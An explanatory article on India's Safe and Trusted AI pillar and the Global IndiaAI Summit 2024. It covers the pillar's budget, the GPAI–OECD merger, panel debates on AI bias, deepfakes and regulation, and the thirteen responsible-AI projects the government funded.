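# Safe and trusted AI at the Global IndiaAI Summit 2024

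## What were the Global IndiaAI Summit and the Safe and Trusted AI pillar?

The Global IndiaAI Summit was a two-day conference on artificial intelligence that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. The ministry used it to discuss how to carry out the IndiaAI Mission, a national AI programme the government had approved four months earlier. India also chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, that year and hosted its ministers at the summit. One public session, on safety, trust and governance, corresponded to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, the smallest of the mission's seven parts.

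### The IndiaAI Mission and its pillars

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or about 1.25 billion dollars. A unit called IndiaAI, within the Digital India Corporation, runs it. The government calls the mission's parts pillars. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the announcement on the prime minister's website, explains what each pillar is for. The amounts in the table come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer that the junior minister Jitin Prasada gave to the upper house of Parliament on 20 December 2024. The percentages are calculated from those amounts.

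| Pillar | What it pays for | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | A shared pool of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Large Indian models, including models for particular sectors | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI start-ups, from first idea to product | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
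| FutureSkills | University courses and fellowships, and training labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI applications for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | A single point of access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools, checklists, guidelines and governance frameworks | 20.46 | 0.2% |
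| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The cabinet justified the last pillar by citing the need for "adequate guardrails" around the development and use of AI. The pillar is meant to fund "Responsible AI" projects, a loose term for work on making AI systems fair, explainable and respectful of privacy. The planned output includes Indian-made tools and frameworks, such as software that helps developers check whether a model treats one group of people worse than another. It also includes self-assessment checklists for innovators, guidelines and governance frameworks. The announcement does not provide for a regulator, compulsory tests or penalties, so developers may choose whether to use what the pillar produces.

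The pillar's budget is small. At the mission's own exchange rate, 20.46 crore rupees is about 2.5 million dollars, or half a million a year. Computing gets 223 times as much, and the allowance for overheads is five times as large. Some of the gap reflects prices more than priorities, since GPUs cost much more than checklists and a few crore rupees can fund a fair amount of university research. By the time of Prasada's answer, the ministry had chosen eight projects. The budget will pay for grants and documents, but it is unlikely to cover a permanent staff of testers with their own computers unless money comes from elsewhere.

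The more expensive parts of the mission have meanwhile grown beyond what was planned. India had 38,000 GPUs in the shared pool by late 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. By August 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) and approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, as the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

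### The summit and the GPAI meetings

The summit took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. GPAI's official report lists 12 "side sessions", 2,000 people attending in person and more than 10,000 online. These are the organisers' figures and are approximate. *INDIAai Mission* (2024), the closing-day text published by FinTech BizNews, gives the online audience as around 9,000 in its opening paragraph and over 10,000 in the list below it.

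The sessions were "side" sessions because GPAI's governing bodies were meeting in the same building. The public could attend them or watch the organisers' live stream. The trade-press account *Global IndiaAI Summit concludes* (2024) describes the additional meetings of GPAI delegates and experts as closed.

France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019 to bring policymakers and AI researchers together, and it began work in 2020. Its secretariat sat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body through which 38 mostly wealthy countries coordinate policy. By 2024 GPAI had 29 members and India was its lead chair, according to Digital India's *Global IndiaAI Summit* (2024).

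GPAI was also close to losing the host of its secretariat. The OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. Members extended the agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and set up a working group to find a longer-term arrangement. *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat*, a concept note (GPAI, 2024), describes this history. The working group offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's own work on AI and keep the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger in March. India proposed to host an "exceptional Council meeting" in July, and Serbia, the next chair, was to lead another in the last quarter of the year.

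S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and most senior civil servant, acknowledged in the summit report that a mid-year AI summit was unusual for India and attributed the timing to how fast AI was changing. The hosting agreement expired three days before the summit, which seems to be the more pressing reason.

The ministers in New Delhi announced the merger under the name "integrated partnership". It joined all OECD and GPAI members, 44 countries in total, as the OECD (2024) explained in *GPAI and OECD unite to advance coordinated international efforts for trustworthy AI*. Six of the 44, including India, were outside the OECD. The members agreed to take part on an equal footing, so non-OECD countries would have the same say over the work programme and budget as OECD countries. The two bodies' expert groups were to become one community, served by a secretariat at the OECD. Other countries could join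 if they adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles from 2019, and the existing members agreed by consensus.

Prasada chaired the ministers' meeting in New Delhi on 3 July. The government's account, the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), credits the consensus to "extensive discussions and deliberations". But GPAI's Executive Council had approved the detailed plan on 26 June and sent it to the ministers for written approval. They had until 28 June to respond, and silence counted as consent, so most of the negotiating was over before the delegates arrived.

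The ministers mentioned safety in the *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration*, where they acknowledged risks from AI including malicious use, misinformation and disinformation, and "harmful biases leading to discrimination" (GPAI, 2024). They pledged to foster trustworthy AI and to cooperate, but did not commit to any particular measure against these risks.

### Where safety stood on the agenda

Seven of the 12 side sessions carried the IndiaAI label in the official agenda from IndiaAI (2024), one for each pillar of the mission. The other five covered health, international cooperation, the Global South, skills for civil servants, and farming. Each pillar got 90 minutes, so safety had as much time as computing, although their budgets were far from equal.

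The safety session, "Ensuring Safety, Trust, and Governance in the AI Age", ran from 17:00 to 18:30 on 3 July, the last slot of the day, in the larger programme's first auditorium. The GPAI ministers' meeting was scheduled to end at 16:30, so delegates could in principle have attended. But another session, "Collaborative AI on Global Partnership", also began at 17:00 in a different room. The organisers meant it for GPAI members, AI experts and industry, and it covered the global AI divide, meaning unequal access to the resources that AI development needs. The natural session for foreign delegates therefore overlapped with the safety session, which the organisers had promised would also cover international cooperation.

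The agenda's description of the safety session is broad and rather promotional. It promises discussion of India's ethical guidelines and of the country's "dedication to creating a secure and trustworthy digital environment". Bias, misinformation and deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that pass for recordings of real people or events) are all absent from it. The organisers placed two of these subjects elsewhere:

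- The session on large language models, at 11:30 on 3 July, was to cover the biases of such models, fairness, and ways to reduce misinformation, along with India's many languages and intellectual property.
- The session on data, at 14:30 on 4 July, was to discuss how better and more representative datasets could reduce bias.

This was a defensible way to divide the work. A model trained on little text in a given Indian language will probably serve its speakers badly, and the people who build models and collect data are the ones who can fix that. But the division makes the safety session alone a poor guide to what the summit covered. Speakers also did not keep strictly to this division, and bias came up in the safety panel as well.

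### How Indian law reached online content in 2024

India had no dedicated AI law in July 2024, but existing law still applied to harmful AI-made content. The Information Technology Act of 2000 punishes several offences that a deepfake can involve, including identity theft, violation of privacy and the publication of sexually explicit material (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Someone who cheats by impersonating another person online faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, MeitY told Parliament in *Potential Dangers Posed by AI Tools* (2023).

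Those penalties fall on the person who commits the offence, who may be hard to find. The government's main lever over platforms is section 79 of the same Act, *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (reproduced by UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office). It protects an "intermediary", a service such as a social network that carries or stores other people's material, from liability for what its users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, a platform must broadly act as a carrier of the material and not as its author or editor, observe due diligence, and promptly remove unlawful material once it has actual knowledge of it or the government notifies it.

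MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* spelled out what due diligence means. As they stood in 2024, the rules required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting eleven types of content, including impersonation and information that is patently false or misleading. A platform had 36 hours to take down unlawful material after a court order or government notice, and 72 hours to resolve most user complaints about prohibited content. It had 24 hours to act when a person complained of a nude or sexual image of themselves, or of impersonation, "including artificially morphed images". A platform that broke the rules lost its safe harbour and could face prosecution over its users' posts. The largest social networks also had to appoint a compliance officer resident in India and report every month on complaints, among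 other duties.

MeitY held that the existing rules already covered deepfakes. In *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a reply to Parliament five months before the summit, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said that deepfakes were another form of misinformation, powered by AI, and that the rules therefore prohibited them. He also cited an advisory of 26 December 2023 in which the ministry told platforms to identify and remove them.

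That reading is plausible for misinformation, but much less so for bias. The 2021 rules govern platforms and what users post on them, so they do not cover a bank's lending model or a hospital's diagnostic tool. They mention bias only in requiring the largest social networks to consider whether the automated tools they use to detect certain illegal content are prone to bias and discrimination when they review those tools. A developer who wanted to check any other kind of AI system for unfairness would find no procedure in the rules and would have to look to voluntary tools of the kind the Safe and Trusted AI pillar was meant to fund.

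The government kept relying on the same rules after the summit. When a member of Parliament asked in December 2024 whether it planned a law on AI, the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced none. His reply, MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), cited the 2021 rules and the threat of losing safe harbour, a 2023 data protection law, and an advisory group on an AI framework for India. It also listed the July summit among the government's efforts.

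## What did the summit's speakers say about bias, deepfakes and regulation?

Speakers at the safety session disagreed about how much new AI regulation India needed. Deepak Goel, who coordinated MeitY's cyber law division, defended existing law, while two researchers on the panel wanted strict rules or certificates for particular sectors. The panel discussed bias in some detail and misinformation more briefly. Deepfakes may have come up, but the official record does not show anyone naming them.

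### The panel and the record of it

S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, gave the keynote, and Jibu Elias, who led a responsible-computing programme in India for Mozilla, moderated. GPAI's official report lists seven panellists and paraphrases five of them in a paragraph each. It includes nothing from Arjun Goswami, public policy director at the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, or Mahaveer Singhvi of the foreign ministry. IndiaAI's article about the session also lists both without quoting them. They may not have attended, or the note-takers may have left them out. Singhvi did speak at the next day's session on the Global South, where he said that 119 countries had never taken part in a global discussion on AI and that poor data often makes AI systems biased.

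GPAI's summary of the safety session is partly wrong. It lists "cost-effective GPU services" and "PARAM series supercomputers", a family of Indian-built machines, among the topics, but none of the remarks that GPAI prints from the safety panel concerns supercomputers or the price of GPUs. Nearly the same list appears in the summaries of the session on computing infrastructure, where it makes sense, and the session on global collaboration. The mistake goes back to the first day of the summit. India Education Diary's *Two days’ Global INDIAai Summit 2024 kickstarted today at New Delhi* (2024), which looks like a repost of the ministry's press release, has the list in all three places. The later GPAI report rewords the sentence but keeps the mistake.

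Other slips look like mishearings. GPAI quotes the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw on risks "which are AI bricks", but DataLEADS's *India’s AI mission to benefit society”, says Union IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2024) has "the risks that AI brings". It also quotes Goel on "43A FDI rules". FDI usually means foreign direct investment, and Goel almost certainly meant the SPDI rules, which protect sensitive personal data under section 43A of the Information Technology Act. These errors are mildly reassuring because they suggest that GPAI worked from a recording or transcript and did not make up the remarks afterwards.

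IndiaAI's article has more direct quotation but makes a worse mistake, describing UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI as legally binding. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, uses recommendations to set norms that its members apply voluntarily, without ratifying them as they would a treaty. GPAI's paraphrase of Tim Curtis, the UNESCO official on the panel, contains no such claim, so IndiaAI's writer may have introduced the error. A companion article by IndiaAI (2024) on the opening ceremony puts the mission's budget at 11.2 billion dollars, about nine times the true figure.

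The organisers streamed the safety panel, but a recording is not easy to find. GPAI published a separate report on the health session, *Convening on Global Health and AI* (2024), and apparently none on safety. The main records of the panel are therefore two short accounts, both from bodies involved in the summit. They agree on the gist of what most panellists said, though not always on the wording. Krishnan's keynote is better documented because the Press Trust of India, a news agency, covered it.

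### Bias and explanation

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, described fairness as aligning a system's decisions with social, ethical and legal standards. IndiaAI reports his example of a bank's loan manager, who tends to be biased against people without money (the article says "towards", presumably by mistake). A lender has to treat applicants differently according to whether they can repay, so unequal treatment alone does not make a decision unfair. Someone must decide which differences are acceptable. Ravindran doubted that there was a ready answer for India, where notions of bias and the ways people express it vary with language and culture. For instance, a list of insulting terms that works as a test in Hindi may miss most of what a Tamil speaker would find offensive.

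Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, had gone further earlier that day in the session on large language models. According to GPAI, she said there was no agreed definition of bias and that "we can never build a bias-free system". She also said language models reflected an outsider's view of Indian culture and that AI systems sometimes produced stereotypical images.

Bali's conclusion does not follow from the lack of an agreed definition of bias alone. If people disagree about what bias is, a developer cannot prove to everyone's satisfaction that a system is free of it, but the system might still be unbiased by one definition, or even by all of them. To show that no system can satisfy them all, she would also need to establish that some definitions conflict.

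Definitions of fairness often conflict. Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two districts, and 80 in the first would repay a loan but only 40 in the second would. A perfect model approves exactly those people. That is fair if fairness means equal error rates, since the model makes no mistakes in either district, but unfair if it means equal approval rates, since twice as many people are approved in the first. If the bank instead approves 60 people in each district, it must reject at least 20 in the first who would have repaid and lend to at least 20 in the second who will not.

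So Bali was right in the sense that no system can satisfy every reasonable definition at once when groups differ in this way. This matters less in practice because developers can choose a definition that suits the use, publish it and measure against it. Bali advised developers to be sensitive to the problem when they collect data. That is sensible for language models, whose faults often come from missing or lopsided text, but it would not help the bank, whose model already has all the data it needs. On the same panel, Ganesh Ramakrishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay recommended decile.org, a set of tools for selecting subsets of data, to make bias less likely.

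Ravindran's most useful point was about measurement. A system that is right 80% of the time overall, he said, may perform differently depending on the kind of example it handles. Suppose, as another invented case, that 1,000 patients use a symptom checker, 900 of them in Hindi and 100 in Gondi, a language of central India:

| Language | Patients | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 900 | 774 | 86% |
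| Gondi | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The overall figure is accurate, but it would badly mislead a clinic in a Gondi-speaking district. If the developer raised accuracy in Hindi to 90%, the overall figure would rise to 83.6% without helping that clinic, because the checker would still be wrong for 74 of the 100 Gondi speakers. The remedy is to report results separately for each group, which takes more work in India than in most countries. Mohit Sewak of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the language-model session that India had 22 constitutionally recognised languages and about 10,500 dialects. Even 100 test cases for each recognised language would total 2,200, before any breakdown by region, sex or income.

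Ravindran also wanted stronger guarantees where mistakes do more harm, as in healthcare or nuclear technology. An 80% success rate may be tolerable in a film recommender but is alarming in a system that decides who needs urgent treatment.

Ravindran argued that people trust systems whose decisions they can understand, and that explanations in India must reach people with little schooling, including those in villages. This is harder than translating a technical explanation into more languages. Telling a rejected borrower that the bank found no record of regular income, and that six months of receipts might change the decision, would help more than listing the variables the model weighed most heavily. Neither account of the session records how he proposed to produce such explanations or check that they matched what the model had done.

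At the data session the next day, Gaurav Godhwani of CivicDataLab, which works on opening up public data, proposed a framework called Parakh that would let users report bias they perceived in an algorithm, much as shoppers report errors to an online store. These reports could uncover problems that developers had not thought to test for. But people would have to notice the bias first, and one person often can't. An applicant rejected by a bank, for example, cannot tell how it treated everyone else. Complaints could therefore supplement tests that compare results across groups, but not replace them.

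### Who should set the rules, and when

In his keynote, Krishnan discussed how much of the fear of technology is justified. According to Rediff's *AI Fears vs. Opportunities*, which carries the news agency's report, he accepted that some people feared machines more intelligent than humans, but thought the West exaggerated the risks. He was less worried about job losses in India than elsewhere, because Indian workers could adapt AI systems and build applications more cheaply and might end up in better-paid jobs. He took impersonation, misinformation and invasion of privacy more seriously. He said these fears were "much more real in democracies", and that was where guardrails and "regulations of some form" became important.

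The published versions of the speech differ in tone. According to GPAI, Krishnan said that vigilance can manage the risks of technology and that a "techno-legal framework" (a mix of technical tools and legal duties) is essential for protection. In the news agency's account, he called the harms to society and individuals real fears that the world might just have to live with. According to IndiaAI, he said that guardrails do not guarantee an end to a technology's ill effects. The three accounts are compatible, but GPAI's version alone makes him sound more confident than he was.

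Krishnan mainly compared AI to nuclear technology. He mentioned the film *Oppenheimer* and said that the world had eventually adopted the technology and surrounded it with treaties and conventions, so that it was "used and not unleashed". The comparison supports stronger measures than India was planning, since nuclear treaties bind states and the Safe and Trusted AI pillar offered voluntary tools. AI software is also easier to copy and hide than the reactors and enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors look for. Krishnan did not rule out regulation. Inc42's *India’s AI Regulations Won’t Deter Innovation* (2024) reports that he told an industry conference the same year that India would try to protect both innovation and "vital interests", as it had in its data protection law. He thought that regulating later than other countries could be an advantage, because India could learn from their mistakes.

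Goel gave the fullest defence of existing law. He argued that organisations should answer for the outcomes of their actions and that the law should not punish technology itself. On misinformation, he repeated the ministry's standing view that the Information Technology Act and the rules under it already made platforms accountable. Unresolved complaints went to a committee, probably one of the Grievance Appellate Committees that hear users' appeals against platforms.

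This position has strengths. Fraud is still fraud when it involves AI, and a law written around one technique can go out of date quickly. But liability for outcomes works only if somebody can identify the harm and trace it to a cause. A person whose face appears in a fake video can usually identify the harm, but the Gondi speaker who gets poor medical advice probably cannot identify it or trace its cause, and the platform rules do not help.

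Urvashi Aneja, founding director of the research group Digital Futures Lab, wanted developers to do more to prevent harm. She proposed data cards, short descriptions of the data behind an AI product, which she compared to nutrition labels on food. She suggested that the government could make them compulsory. She also asked for certification by sector, openness about how companies govern themselves and share data, and more gender diversity among those who build AI and make policy. She said public institutions should set the goals for AI in healthcare, where start-ups now choose the uses. She wanted the government to consult civil society and the communities that AI affects.

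Data cards would cost little to produce, and one could have warned the clinic in the invented example. If the card had shown that 2% of the training data was in Gondi, the clinic would have had good reason to ask for separate test results. The card would not supply those results, because it describes what went into a system and gives little information about how well the system works. The comparison with food labels is also weak because shoppers choose what to buy, whereas borrowers and patients seldom choose the AI system that a bank or hospital uses on them. Data cards would often be more useful to the hospital's purchasing office or a regulator. If ordinary users are to read them, the cards would also have to meet Ravindran's demand for explanations that a villager can follow.

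Aneja and Goel both talked about outcomes but meant different things. Goel meant that the law should hold someone responsible after a harmful outcome. Aneja meant that society should decide in advance what it wanted from AI products and that companies should then "innovate towards that vision". Goel's approach lets a company release a product and defend it later, whereas Aneja's would require somebody to set a standard first, and probably to test products against it.

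She expected companies to object that this would hold back innovation, and replied that regulation could support innovation by creating markets for beneficial products, as it had for electric vehicles. (IndiaAI prints her general argument and GPAI adds the example.) When a government limits exhaust emissions, makers of clean cars gain customers. A rule that hospitals may buy only certified diagnostic tools could do the same for developers who test their products well. But fairness is harder to measure than exhaust emissions, as the bank example shows, because the regulator must first choose between definitions. Her argument is therefore strongest in sectors that already agree on what counts as good performance, as medicine often does.

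Ravindran's position was close to Aneja's. He thought AI regulation should be specific to each sector, with strict rules in some and room for deviation in others. This fits his point about accuracy, since the acceptable error rate depends on the use. Regulators in fields such as banking and medicine would then need people who could evaluate models, but nobody discusses this need in either account of the session. At the health session, Ankit Modi of Qure.ai, a company that sells AI for reading medical scans, asked for regulatory bodies to evaluate the quality of models. The request is notable because these bodies would regulate his own company, although an established company with products in about 100 countries may find approval easier to obtain than a new competitor would. Debjani Ghosh, president of the technology industry association NASSCOM, was more cautious about regulation at the session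 on global collaboration. She wanted an innovation-friendly environment with attention to ethics and warned against focusing only on regulation.

Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for India's software industry, raised a different concern, that India would depend on foreign AI and become a "digital colony". To gain "strategic autonomy", the ability to act without relying on another country's technology, he proposed using the size of India's domestic market, some "nuanced ring-fencing" of it, and industrial research before products exist. He argued that digital public infrastructure, the shared systems India built for identity and payments, would not be enough. This directly challenged the government's favourite model. Vaishnaw had praised the same infrastructure that morning as a way to keep any single company from monopolising a technology, according to Lokmat Times' *Collective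 effort must to harness AI's potential while limiting user harms* (2024).

Autonomy and safety overlap only partly, although Sharma's place on the panel might suggest a closer link. A model built in India might reflect the insider's view of Indian culture that Bali found missing, and Indian authorities could inspect it more easily. But it could work just as badly for Gondi speakers as an American model. Sharma wanted to combine technology with law so that people would follow the rules in practice, which put him closer to Krishnan on enforcement.

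Unlike Sharma, Curtis favoured common global standards like those for human rights. He argued that the central problem was how AI amplified existing social, political and cultural relations. He also promoted UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a set of 300 questions that helps governments judge how prepared they are for AI. It could show a ministry where its rules are weak, but like the rest of UNESCO's work on AI ethics, it doesn't require the government to strengthen them.

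### Misinformation and deepfakes

In his opening speech, a month after the results of India's general election, Vaishnaw said voters had seen how big a threat misinformation and fake news could be, and that "that threat gets multiplied manifold by the power of AI" (quoted most fully in Lokmat Times' *Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024)). The junior minister Jitin Prasada had already made this point, according to The Federal's *Global efforts must to deal with AI risks, dangers*. Vaishnaw called for countries to agree on limits for the technology together, and for governments to work with industry to contain the harm. Business Today's *Global AI Summit* (2024) adds that he acknowledged regulation in the European Union and executive orders in the United States.

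GPAI's report does not mention the election. Its paraphrase of Vaishnaw's speech includes only a general remark that AI could threaten "democratic communities", and its version of Prasada's speech has nothing on misinformation. The minister's most newsworthy remark about AI risk is therefore known only from journalists' reports.

Evidence from the election gives his claim limited support. Most false material came from "cheapfakes" (simple edits, wrong labels and real footage taken out of context), according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections*. Project Shakti, a Google-backed fact-checking project, found that only 2% of the stories it reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI-generated content. That figure counts stories, not viewers, so one widely shared deepfake could matter more than it suggests, and fact-checkers may have missed some convincing fakes.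 Still, the low figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI had already multiplied the threat many times over.

The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* gives deepfakes a larger role, calling them a key part of the 2024 elections. But it was published before voting ended, and its examples include lifelike videos of dead political leaders, which it does not consider strictly nefarious. Both accounts can be right, because AI-made video was a visible part of the campaign while most deception still used older methods. Vaishnaw's remark is more convincing as a warning about later elections than as a description of the one India had just held.

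It is less clear how much the summit's sessions discussed deepfakes. The word "deepfake" does not appear in GPAI's report. In the safety session, Goel talked about misinformation in general, and Krishnan came closest to deepfakes when he mentioned impersonation. The organisers had assigned misinformation to the session on language models, but GPAI's report includes no remarks on it from that session's speakers. Two start-ups at the accompanying exhibition worked with the relevant technology. Dubverse sold AI dubbing and synthetic speech, and Thrifty AI made "artificial humans" that look and talk like real people. GPAI describes both as promising businesses and does not mention possible misuse. Speakers may well have discussed deepfakes in unpublished remarks, but the record shows no detailed debate about how to detect them, label them or compensate their victims.

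Krishnan named one requirement, a mechanism for identifying the right information when false information is plentiful. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had raised a technical version of this idea at GPAI's previous summit in December 2023. He asked whether a software watermark could mark material as AI-generated, and suggested an audit that would sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities (PMIndia). A watermark would help with deepfakes if the companies that make AI tools applied it and users could not remove it. But it shows only where an image came from. An old video of a riot with a false date would carry no watermark and would still deceive people. Most of the false material in the 2024 election was closer to that kind of video than to a deepfake.

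## Did the summit lead to the government's AI safety projects and its AI Safety Institute?

The summit cannot have prompted the first set of safety projects, because the government had invited applications for them six months earlier. It could have influenced the second set and the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. But the official announcements of both do not mention the summit, and other origins are more likely. In October 2026, a senior official still described the Institute's "formal constitution" as a future step.

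### The first project call

MeitY opened its first project call on 22 December 2023 and closed it on 4 February 2024. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission a month later, so the call ran under an older scheme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence, which had its own "Responsible AI" pillar. MeitY's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI* offered ten grants of up to two years and listed ten themes. The mission inherited the grants, and by the time the results came out, the government was describing the call as part of the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024).

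The results came in October 2024, three months after the summit, so the summit might have affected the choice of winners. But one winning project, CivicDataLab's ParakhAI, clearly predated the summit, where Gaurav Godhwani presented it as Parakh. Applications had closed five months before he spoke, so he was probably describing a proposal the ministry already had.

The ministry chose eight projects from more than 2,000 proposals, a success rate of at most 0.4%. Applicants could submit more than one proposal, so the share of applicants who won may have been higher. The ministry made two fewer awards than it had planned.

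Two themes, tools for checking whether an algorithm is fair and ethical frameworks for AI, received no awards under their own names. The gap in fairness tools is mostly a matter of labels, since one winner is building fairness tests under the certification theme. The gap in ethical frameworks seems to be real. MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), an answer to Parliament, lists "Ethical AI Frameworks" among the themes that the eight projects cover, but the table attached to the answer contains no such project.

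### The second call and the turn to deepfakes

The second call opened on 10 December 2024, and the government named five winners on 7 October 2025. They were chosen from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

None of the first call's ten themes concerned deepfakes or watermarks. IndiaAI listed five themes for the second call: watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing, and deepfake detection. Three of the five grants went to deepfake detectors.

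The summit may be one reason for this shift, because Ashwini Vaishnaw warned about misinformation there. But Narendra Modi had already asked about watermarks, and MeitY had already issued an advisory on deepfakes, in December 2023, so the second call would probably have been much the same without the summit.

The awards did not follow the advertised themes closely. No award was labelled as watermarking, ethical frameworks or risk assessment, so ethical frameworks went unfunded for a second time. A project on bias won a grant, although bias was not one of the five themes. The closest project to stress testing was a tool for penetration testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

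The table lists all 13 projects. IITs are Indian Institutes of Technology, IIITs are institutes of information technology, and TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body.

| Call | Theme | Grantees | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Make open-source generative models forget chosen material |
| 1 | Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Reduce bias in datasets and in training |
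| 1 | Bias mitigation | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| 1 | Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explain AI analysis of people's activity in crowds, for security |
| 1 | Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Train models across many sites in a way that withstands attacks |
| 1 | Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Certify the fairness of AI systems in three steps |
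| 1 | Algorithm auditing | CivicDataLab | ParakhAI: involve citizens in auditing algorithms |
| 1 | Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Track-LLM: fill gaps in tests of how people use language models |
| 2 | Deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya: detect deepfakes and support their governance |
| 2 | Deepfake detection | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | AI Vishleshak: detect audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures |
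| 2 | Deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Detect fake voices in real time |
| 2 | Bias mitigation | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Measure gender bias in language models for farming |
| 2 | Penetration testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil: probe generative AI for weaknesses |

The government later returned to stress testing in a separate call. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* requires applicants to build reusable tools that show how AI systems behave under strain, such as a cyber-attack, a surge in traffic or corrupted data. The scope includes testing how well systems serve smaller language communities and clearly reporting the worst case. This resembles Balaraman Ravindran's warning at the summit about overall accuracy figures, but that concern is common among machine-learning researchers, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he inspired the call.

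IndiaAI pays at most 1 crore rupees (about 120,000 dollars) for one year and supplies no hardware or computing power, which is odd because shared computing is the mission's largest expense. A university could stress-test a small open model on its own machines but would struggle to run thousands of trials on a large one.

### How three of the projects should work

**Machine unlearning** removes something a model has learned. Suppose a language model has learned a patient's medical history from a leaked file. Deleting the file does not help, because training has spread the file's influence across the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Retraining the model without the file would work but could cost as much as the original training.

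Researchers therefore usually adjust the existing weights. They assemble a "forget set" (the leaked history) and a "retain set" (ordinary text), and train the model further to do badly on the first and well on the second. In a simple version, the training minimises this quantity:

loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

Loss measures the model's error, and λ sets the weight given to forgetting. A high λ erases more but can damage related knowledge, such as what the model knows about the patient's disease. IIT Jodhpur wants to erase chosen material with as little harm as possible to the model's overall performance, according to the Press Information Bureau. IIT Jodhpur's method may differ from this one.

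Checking the result is difficult because a model that no longer reveals the history in English might still reveal it in Hindi, or when someone rephrases the question. Unlearning works best before release, because anyone who has downloaded an open-source model can keep the old version.

**The fairness certification** at IIIT Delhi has three steps, which the Press Information Bureau calls bias risk assessment, "processing for metrics" and bias testing. The second phrase is unclear, but it presumably means choosing how to measure unfairness and how much to allow. An assessor checking the invented symptom checker that served Gondi speakers badly would first identify language as a risk, then might set a maximum gap of 10 percentage points between groups, and finally run the test. The checker would fail because its gap was 60 points.

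The second step matters most because someone has to choose a definition of fairness. A system can pass under one definition and fail under another, as with the invented bank model, so a certificate should state which one was used. This project comes closest to what Urvashi Aneja and Ravindran asked for at the summit, but the ministry's deadline for proposals had passed months before they spoke.

**Saakshya**, whose name means "evidence" in Hindi, is a "multi-agent, RAG-enhanced framework". "Multi-agent" means that several AI programs divide the work. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model, which then writes an answer. The official announcement gives only the project's title, so this account of how it might work is inference. One agent might examine the face in a video, another the voice, and a third might search for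 earlier copies of the clip. A language model could then combine their findings in a report that gives reasons.

The search could be the most useful part, because it might find that a genuine video with a false date is five years old. An ordinary deepfake detector looks for traces of AI, so it doesn't help with such a video, and neither does a watermark. But the search would fail if the original was not in the database, and a language model can write a persuasive report based on a mistaken finding.

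### Results so far

Vaishnaw made the most specific public claim about results. He told a conference in October 2025 that IIT Jodhpur had a solution that could detect any deepfake with over 90% accuracy, according to NDTV's *India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon* (2025). The government had announced the Saakshya grant only that month, so the figure almost certainly reflects earlier work. NDTV did not report which videos the researchers tested or how often the system flagged real ones.

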